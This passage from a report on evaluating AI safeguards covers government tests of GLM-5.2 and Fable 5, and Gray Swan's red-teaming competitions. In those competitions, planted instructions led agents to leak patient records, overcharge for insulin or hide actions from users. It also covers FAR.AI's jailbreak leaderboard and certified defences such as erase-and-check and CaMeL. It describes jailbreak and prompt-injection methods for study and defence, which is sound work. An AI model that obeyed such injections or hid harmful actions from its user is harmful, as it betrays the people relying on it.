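The automated attacks revealed a difference between GLM-5.2 and the American models, though the first row alone could suggest that GLM-5.2 was immune to prompt injection. CAISI had learned from earlier experiments that hijacking tests should adapt to each system, and that testers should look at results for separate tasks as well as averages. The automated test follows the first lesson better than the second. It used only one malicious goal and one place to hide the malicious instructions, so it can't show whether GLM-5.2 is equally resistant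 to attacks with other goals.

The hacking results depend on how the request is presented. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but helped throughout when an agent was given exploit development as a technical task. This is a weakness if the aim is to stop attackers, who don't have to state their purpose, but blocking such tasks would also hinder security teams.

CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, much as disguised requests had lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy in Anthropic's tests. On the biology questions, CAISI checked compliance and detail but not accuracy, so those results can't show how dangerous the answers were.

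CAISI tested the American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the classifiers and other safeguards that the public gets, but ran the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, without added safeguards, as someone who downloads it might. The comparison is fair to a buyer choosing between those options, but it doesn't show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably. Z.ai's own online service might also do better or worse than the version CAISI tested.

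GLM-5.2's jailbreak results show only how easily someone could misuse it through prompting, because CAISI did not test versions with the trained refusals removed. The prompt injection results are still useful for a model that people can modify, because the attacker is an outsider who can't alter the user's copy, and the user has no reason to weaken it.

Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can keep a skill from attackers. CAISI judged the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open model, to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Defenders therefore had about four months to prepare. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worthwhile because they provide this time before a dangerous skill becomes cheap and widely available.

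### CAISI's verdict on Fable 5

According to Anthropic, CAISI judged both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 to be "extraordinarily strong". This is CAISI's most important judgement of an American model's safeguards. Anthropic did not report how many people took part in the testing, how long they worked, what they tried to obtain or whether they found any jailbreaks.

"Extraordinarily strong" could mean that Fable 5 was much harder to break than other models, or that CAISI's testers failed to break it at all. It evidently didn't mean that the safeguards stopped every attack, since the old ones had let the Amazon technique through. Anthropic also had a strong interest in the verdict, and published it when announcing the model's return. The government's decision to lift the controls makes a favourable assessment plausible, but "extraordinarily strong" can't be compared with AISI's results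 in hours or with the result for any other model.

A short statement from CAISI itself, with the hours its testers worked and the number of jailbreaks they found, would be much better evidence.

### Testing by permission

Governments mostly need developers' consent to get the access that makes their tests valuable. GAO could use public chatbots without permission, and CAISI could download GLM-5.2, but neither could have obtained an unreleased closed model this way, or one with its safeguards off. In Britain, leading companies have voluntarily let AISI test models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework the White House completed in August 2026 is also voluntary and covers models' hacking abilities. Tests of those abilities don't measure robustness, because how well a model can hack doesn't determine how strong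 its safeguards are.

AISI's access to new American models became uncertain in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report, which a British official confirmed. An American official said the policy applied "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

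Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to organisations in the United States. Kelly (2026) described the reports as the second blow to AISI that month in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The reports came just after the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Losing access to Mythos 5.1 also limited what AISI could learn about Fable 5.1, the more heavily protected version of the same model. AISI could attack Fable 5.1 as a customer, but it had no close equivalent with fewer safeguards to compare a jailbreak's answers with. Testing after release also means that attackers can already exploit any weakness AISI finds.

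The White House soon changed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a report in the Telegraph on 11 October, says that American developers may again give AISI early access to their models. The reversal doesn't require them to do so, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can still withhold its next model from the institute until launch.

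## Public competitions and independent leaderboards

Public competitions and independent leaderboards test several companies' models against attacks under the same rules, which developers seldom do in their own tests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. A shared test at least lets buyers compare products on the same attacks.

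### The 2025 agent challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a month-long competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models, which worked as agents in 44 simulated jobs. The attackers had to make an agent break one of the rules of its job. In one case, they had to get another patient's details from an agent that worked as a medical clerk and had the records of 100 patients. In another, they had to make an agent that sold insulin charge $350, despite a legal price cap of $35.

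Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 succeeded. Attackers broke every model, and did so on all the target behaviours.

Prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks that came directly from the agent's user. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. The two kinds of attack did not always involve the same tasks, so some of the gap may be because the injections had easier targets.

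### Three success rates from one competition

Zou and colleagues' paper contains success rates of about 3%, 12.7% and nearly 100%. All three can be true, because they count different things.

| Rate | What counts as one trial | Which attacks |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% | One attempt | Everything that participants tried |
| 12.7% | One user session, which can include several attempts | Everything that participants tried |
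| Nearly 100% | One job, after 10 to 100 attacks on it | Only attacks chosen from those that had already worked |

The first rate is 62,000 divided by 1.8 million, or 3.4%. The second is higher because it is measured per session, and a session with three failed attempts and one successful attempt counts as a success. If every success came from a different session, a rate of 12.7% would mean there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging between three and four attempts each.

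The third rate comes from a benchmark that the researchers built after the competition. They took up to five successful attacks for each combination of job and model, using a stricter automated judge to filter out doubtful ones. This left 4,700 attacks, or about 107 per job, which they ran on 19 models, including two that were not in the competition. A single attack succeeded in 20% to 60% of the jobs, depending on the model. With ten attacks per job, most models failed in nearly all the jobs. Repetition alone would produce about the same result. If each attack has a 20% chance of success and the attacks are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time.

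The 3% includes beginners' first guesses, so it understates what a skilled attacker can do. The benchmark represents an attacker with a collection of techniques that have already worked on the same job, which few criminals would have for a particular company's agent. But techniques can be easy to adapt. Zou and colleagues found one template that needed only a new harmful request each time, and it worked against Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of the jobs and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%.

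### Hijackings that the user does not notice

A second Gray Swan competition dealt only with prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

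An attack usually succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of his urgent emails. A hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline without knowing that anything went wrong.

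Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. In the main rounds, they succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

The secrecy requirement makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the hijacking in about 53% of those cases. Opus hid it only about 24% of the time, so its 0.5% implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. The difference between the two models is therefore 17-fold for hidden hijackings but only about eightfold for all hijackings. A user who notices can mark an email as unread again, but he can't recall a stolen password, so a company worried about theft should use the higher rates. (Seven scenarios had no check on the reply, so even the published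 rates include some hijackings that a user might have spotted.)

Participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often. Successes also kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate until the competition ended, so the participants had not run out of successful attacks.

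### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker who can't practise on one model may be able to develop attacks on another. After the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 challenge, which also showed that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses.

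Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic flaws in how language models follow instructions. The people who beat Opus may instead have been better attackers, or have perfected their technique on easier targets. Participants were free to switch between models, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, an attack that works on the best-defended model is especially dangerous to publish.

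The model used to develop attacks can also determine the result of a test. Gray Swan publicly released 95 attacks on Qwen because none had worked on any closed model. That precaution is sensible, but a developer who tests one of those closed models on the public set should expect a success rate near zero whether or not the model is robust.

Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with almost no changes. One template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and a single participant submitted every version of it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests such attacks may exploit weaknesses that many models share. If so, a company that has one vendor's model check another's work can't assume the two will fail independently.

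### Whether larger or more capable models resist better

Neither competition showed that size or general ability reliably protects a model. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and does better on tests of ability, but Zou and colleagues found that it was not proportionally more robust. The smaller models o3-mini and o4-mini have similar abilities but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks. Reasoning before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

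In the second competition, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on difficult science questions was −0.31, so more capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better. With only 13 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.55 is hard to distinguish from chance. Capability may still help moderately, but it is a poor guide to how robust a particular model is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

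Newer models can be much more robust than their predecessors. In a rerun of the collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. However, some of those attacks came from people attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes the older model look worse in this comparison.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a leaderboard for jailbreaks that get models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Software can combine these into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random and ran them on every model, along with 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand.

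The leaderboard covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers tested the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on half of eight requests in a domain, and then on half of 24 others. They then tested the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 of the domain's requests. An attack that worked on at least three quarters of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

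| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over an estimated $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over an estimated $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this. It counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and it lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, even among the expert's attacks.

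Biology was probably harder because companies filter it more heavily. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Grok's service blocked over 80% of the biology requests before the model could answer, and Gemini's blocked nearly all. Neither blocked any cyber or explosives requests at that stage. Fable 5's service blocked every request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked few chemical requests, but the random and expert attacks still produced no universal jailbreak for that domain, so this kind of filter isn't the only effective safeguard.

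### What the dollar figure measures

FAR.AI spent an average of $58 on random attacks against Grok 4.5 for each universal jailbreak it found. This figure includes the fees for using the model but not the work of building the toolkit or the risk that the developer bans the attacker's account, so it isn't the price at which someone could buy a jailbreak.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second estimate, which is roughly

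$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attacks tried} \times \text{attempts per attack}.$$

The estimate includes a correction for jailbreaks that are minor variations of each other. For Grok 4.5, it ranges from $102 for chemistry to $206 for cyber, compared with the announcement's figure of $24 for cyber. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranges from $307 to $581 in the four domains where random search found a jailbreak. The amounts vary considerably with the assumptions, but Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

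The $14,000 figure was calculated differently because the search found no jailbreaks, so there was no cost per jailbreak to measure. The researchers instead used the 3/n rule to set a lower limit, calculating the cost as if the search could have produced three successes. This limit depends on how much they tested as well as on how strong the safeguards are, since testing twice as many attacks without success would roughly double it. They give the same limit, $14,200, for every case in which random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 on biology. The figure therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

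It is also a limit on the average cost, and some attackers will spend less. If the average were $14,200, someone trying attacks at random would have about a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak before spending more than $1,500.

The automated grader adds uncertainty too, because compared with human labels it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. If those error rates applied evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology, where the grader missed a third of real jailbreaks, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The errors must be less even than that, because ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 passed the threshold in biology. Strong jailbreaks probably produce answers that are easier to recognise. Even so, the leaderboard may well have missed some universal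 jailbreaks, especially in biology.

The graders also did not check whether the answers were accurate. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. Experts could test whether that holds for these jailbreaks by checking the answers from Grok and Gemini.

### What an expert changed

Someone choosing attacks from the random list would have to try about 16, on average, to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, compared with 1.3 from the expert's list. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average falls from 56 to 2.2. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

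The expert mostly found better ways to exploit weaknesses that the random search had already revealed. Random attacks and the expert's attacks nearly always did best in the same domains. A low-effort random search may be enough to find where a weak system needs repair, although its results greatly understate how easily a skilled person can break the system.

The expert's failure against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is encouraging but limited evidence of their robustness. The expert wrote one list of attacks for all models and did not revise it in response to any model's answers. The toolkit also leaves out every method that improves an attack by trying it on the target. Static attacks like these take few resources to run at scale, but adaptive attacks have defeated other defences that looked nearly perfect. Timm and colleagues plan to cover adaptive attacks in a later edition.

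### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks, alone or in combination, can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose jailbreaks that developers can stop with publicly described methods already in use at other companies. Its recommendations include filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of the model's reasoning or internal activity.

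Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against attacks that two competitors withstood, so their developers can't argue that the problem was beyond current technology. A model that passes has withstood only static attacks in five domains, as FAR.AI itself says.

The standard would be easier to apply with a fixed pass mark. "Reliably" could mean on three quarters of requests, as it does on the leaderboard, but an attack that works on 60% of requests about explosives would still be worrying. The leaderboard also doesn't score wrongly refused requests, so a developer could meet the standard by blocking all chemistry questions, including those from students.

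FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted copy before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The published report includes no replies from the developers.

### Newer results

FAR.AI ran these tests in the weeks starting 29 June and 13 July 2026. The ranking is already out of date for buyers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer flagship models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of these. In its benchmark for chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates can't be used to update FAR.AI's ranking, because a model can occasionally give a harmful answer without having a universal jailbreak.

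Gray Swan's latest competition ran from 16 to 27 November and included 24 models. Attackers succeeded in between 0.3% of attempts (against GPT-6.1 Terra) and 11.4% (against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL). This spread was at least as wide as in the competition published in March, although the tasks and attackers differed.

On 1 December, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index, described in its *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. It gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. This prevents a model from winning by refusing everything, but a combined score can hide large differences in robustness. If refusals counted twice as much as harmless answers, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless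 ones would score 90. A model that refused 99% and answered 72% would get the same score, although the first would fail to refuse ten times as many harmful requests. Judging robustness therefore requires looking at the refusal rate under attack separately.

### Prizes, simulations and sponsors

Competitions bring in many people who think differently, and a single participant can find what everyone else missed, as happened with the widely reusable template. Gray Swan hid the models' names, so participants couldn't favour or avoid a particular company. In the second competition, most models faced attacks from 130 to 160 people each.

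But the prizes were small for the amount of work. The second competition's $40,000 came to about 15 cents per attempt, or less than $5 per successful attack. The 2025 challenge awarded some prizes for total successes, which encourages people to repeat an attack that works and avoid difficult targets. Opus 4.5 received 12,000 attempts in the second competition, while Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600. If the best attackers moved on to easier models, Opus's 0.5% success rate understates what they could have achieved if they had kept trying. Paying some of them by the hour to keep attacking the hardest model would test this.

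Simulated tools are another weakness of these competitions. In the second competition, attacks worked least often on coding agents, at 2.5% compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect this is partly because they built the coding scenarios from records of real work, which may resemble the models' safety training. If they are right, the less realistic scenarios made agents look more vulnerable than they are in real use.

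Some of the tested systems also lacked safeguards that are present in the products customers use. The organisers of the second competition asked companies to switch off their filters, so the results show only how robust the models are without them. FAR.AI tested closed models through the companies' APIs, with the safeguards that run there. Artificial Analysis does the same for closed models and runs open models without added classifiers.

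Developers were also involved in the competitions. Anthropic proposed the second one, advised on its design and had co-authors on the paper. Its model came first, and the model from Google, which had no co-authors, came last. This doesn't show that anyone skewed the results. Programs checked most of the harmful actions, and the test environment is public, so outsiders can run their own attacks in it. Anthropic's model also ranked above Google's in FAR.AI's separate test, but the results for xAI differed. Grok 4 was among the more robust models when Dziemian and colleagues reran the planted instructions, while Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The two tests used different versions of Grok and different attacks, with prompt injections in the first and jailbreaks in FAR.AI's.

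Gray Swan gives participating developers the successful attacks on their own models, which they can use for training. That should make the next models safer, but it also makes later scores harder to interpret, because a developer may have fixed the underlying weakness or only trained the model to recognise last year's attacks. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for a similar reason. Publishing the success rates of both old and new attacks on the same model would show how much of the improvement extends to attacks the developer has never seen.

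## What mathematical proofs can guarantee

However hard testers try, they can send a system only a finite number of inputs. A robustness certificate covers every input in a defined set. It is a proof about one system $g$, one input $x$ and one set $S$ of permitted changes:

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ in } S.$$

A certificate might prove that an attacker who alters each pixel of a stop-sign photograph by at most 2 steps out of 255 can't change the network's label. The proof covers every picture the attacker could produce within that limit, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented. But it doesn't cover changes of 3 steps, or any other photograph. It also doesn't show that the label is right, since a network that labels every picture "stop sign" would earn a certificate every time. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of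 test pictures that the network labels correctly and has a certificate for.

### Exact proofs for small networks

Many networks consist of units that output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a verifier knows which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. The difficulty is that $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Ten units can have 1,024 patterns, and 300 units can have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

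Verification programs avoid most of these cases by calculating the range of values each unit can take under the permitted changes. They then split into cases only the units that could be either on or off. This often works well, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually use conservative methods, which either prove the claim or reach no conclusion, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists.

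The annual competition for these programs gives a good picture of what they can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes one set of problems about 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs. The first attempts to prove properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each proof.

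The winning program solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems. It proved the claim in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while the text classifiers had about 4,000.

Proofs still take a lot of computing time, even for networks that researchers train to be easy to verify. One of the competition's organisers checked six such image classifiers on 10,000 pictures each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, and 5% of the checks ran out of time. The training also makes networks less accurate. Of two networks tested on small pictures in ten categories, the one with the higher certified accuracy labelled 57% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy was 35% for changes of up to 8 steps out of 255.

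Verifiers are software, so they can have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner was one of the eight, with a single such failure. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) takes a different approach that works with networks of any size. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the network label them all and returns the most common label. An attacker's small change then has little effect because the random noise is much larger.

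Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network gives the top label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies. The vote will then stay the same for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This version makes the cautious assumption that all the other votes go to a single rival label. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

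The proof considers every possible network that gives the top label to 99% of the noisy copies and finds the one that is easiest to fool. That network has a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length $d$ lowers the top label's share to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example's worst case, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to about 91%. At length 1.16 the share reaches 50%, and the other label could win. A real network's share can't fall further than this, though it may fall less.

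Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could take one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 brightness values, so a change of length 1.16 spread evenly across them would move each by less than one step. A guarantee up to that length falls far short of covering a sticker on a stop sign.

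Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and a lower limit on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 99,000 of the copies get the top label, this limit is about 0.989 and the radius shrinks only slightly, to 1.15. If 99 out of 100 copies agreed, the limit would be about 0.91 and the radius 0.67. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would be only about 1.9. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test on 500 pictures could produce an average of up to 0.5 false certificates.

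In 2019, smoothing was the only certified method that anyone had made work on full-size pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These were the original results:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Four months later, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reported higher certified accuracy at every radius for networks also trained on adversarial images.

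These certificates apply to the outcome of the vote, not to the network's individual predictions. A company that certified the vote but deployed the network alone to save computing would have no guarantee.

### Why language is harder

Small pixel changes are a reasonable threat model for an attacker who wants a picture to look normal. But Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that jailbreakers don't care whether a person would notice their changes. They can reword the whole request, translate it or spread it over several messages.

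No known measure of the distance between two texts matches the difference in the harm they can do. Adding "not" to a sentence changes it by one word but can reverse its meaning. In the detective novel example, asking for the murderer's name and asking which character should look guilty in the last scene of a school play share few words, but answering either question gives away the ending. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that researchers have not yet developed mathematical models that adequately describe such changes in meaning.

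One workaround is to convert sentences into numbers and measure the distance between those. In a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues include, a language model turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. A verifier can then prove that a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. The proof covers infinitely many points, but a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the points.

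*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method tries to certify that tiny changes to the numbers representing a text won't change the model's choice of next token. For changes of 0.002, it succeeded on 40% of 50 samples. A less cautious setting raised this to 54% but apparently produced some false certificates. GPT-2 is one of the largest language models to get such certificates, yet today's big open-weight models have thousands of times as many parameters. Attackers also have to change the words themselves, so they cannot make changes as small as 0.002. Each certificate covers only one token, while a harmful answer contains hundreds.

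### What certificates for text prove

Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem of meaning by certifying against something countable, the number of tokens an attacker adds to a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that classifies text as harmful or harmless. The system runs the filter on the prompt, deletes the last token and runs it again, up to a fixed number of deletions, such as 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions must be the original request, so the filter checks it without the added tokens, whatever they were.

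The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate on plain harmful requests. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that rate was 92% on a standard list of 520 requests. A smaller classifier trained for the task caught all 120 harmful requests in its test set, although by the 3/n rule it could still miss up to 2.5% of similar ones. Llama 2 passed at least 97% of harmless prompts, and the smaller classifier passed at least 98%.

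The system needs much more computation if the attacker can add tokens anywhere in the prompt, not just at the end. For a 50-token prompt, it has to check 20 shortened versions to cover up to 20 tokens added at the end, and about 800 if those tokens could form a block anywhere. If the attacker can scatter six tokens through the prompt, the system has to check about 18 million versions. On the much shorter prompts in the experiments, the smaller classifier took 0.3 seconds to rule out two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to rule out six.

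The guarantee also assumes that the attacker leaves the original request intact. If the attacker rewords the request instead of adding text to it, the system has no added text to delete. The proof also doesn't cover requests that the filter would miss even when they are stated plainly, so the 92% depends on how closely the test list resembles what attackers really ask. Erase-and-check defends well against the universal text attack of 2023, which added strings to ordinary requests, but poorly against a jailbreak that disguises the request itself.

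Smoothing can give guarantees against changed tokens as well as added ones. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) delete random parts of the user's text, show the model many of the resulting copies and combine the results. Suppose a request has 100 tokens and each copy keeps ten. If an attacker changes five tokens, 58% of the copies will contain none of them, so the attacker can affect the model's response to at most 42%. If the model would refuse more than 92% of copies of the original request, it will still refuse a majority after any such change. If the attacker changes ten tokens, 67% of the responses can be affected, and even refusing every copy of the original request would not guarantee a majority of refusals after the change.

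A model can barely understand a request with nine tenths of its words missing, so Cheng and colleagues train it to reconstruct the meaning from fragments. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks on a version of Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a test result against one family of attacks, whereas the certificate covers any attack that changes no more than the permitted number of tokens.

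*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents another defence of this type, which also works with closed models because it needs no access to their internals.

Other recent work proves bounds on the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer to a fixed prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) introduces a verifier that explores the possible answers and adds up their probabilities. If it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 70% and unacceptable ones with 10%, the true chance of an acceptable answer is between 70% and 90%. Exploring further narrows the range. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for similar guarantees about very rare failures.

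These bounds are useful against attackers who repeat a request. If a proof showed that a prompt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, an attacker who sent it 1,000 times would have at most a 0.1% chance of success. But they could switch to another prompt, which would need its own proof.

### Guarantees from system design

Some AI agent designs limit what the agent can do after reading a text, which avoids having to predict how the model will react to it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted material. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) extends this idea.

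*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail and gives an example much like this one. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and tell him that a meeting starts at three.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message. It never sees the channel.
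2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the channel and returns an address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources.

If someone plants a message in the channel telling the assistant to delete all the user's files, the assistant won't delete them, because the program has no step for deleting files. The planted message can at most make the quarantined model return a wrong value, such as the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The policy can then block the outgoing message. However, the rule in step 4 would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted channel. Someone has to decide whether the assistant should ask the user,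 trust the channel or refuse.

This guarantee does not need a measure of distance between texts, because the attacker may write anything. It assumes that the interpreter works correctly, that the policies are right and that the user is honest. CaMeL therefore does not defend against jailbreaks, in which the attacker writes the request that the privileged model treats as trusted.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents, with comparable task performance. The proof can still hold when some injections succeed, because the guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, and some injections only change what a permitted answer says.

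### How much work a protected agent can still do

AgentDojo's tasks suit this design because the privileged model can plan them without seeing the data. These plans average about five tool calls. Operating a computer through its screen is much harder to plan because the next click usually depends on the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write every likely alternative in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches.

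Three agents were tested on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. For each agent, the table includes only the tasks that agent had completed without the protection.

| Agent | Tasks | Completed with protection on the first try | Completed within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 60 | 42% | 65% |
| OpenCUA | 76 | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28% | 57% |

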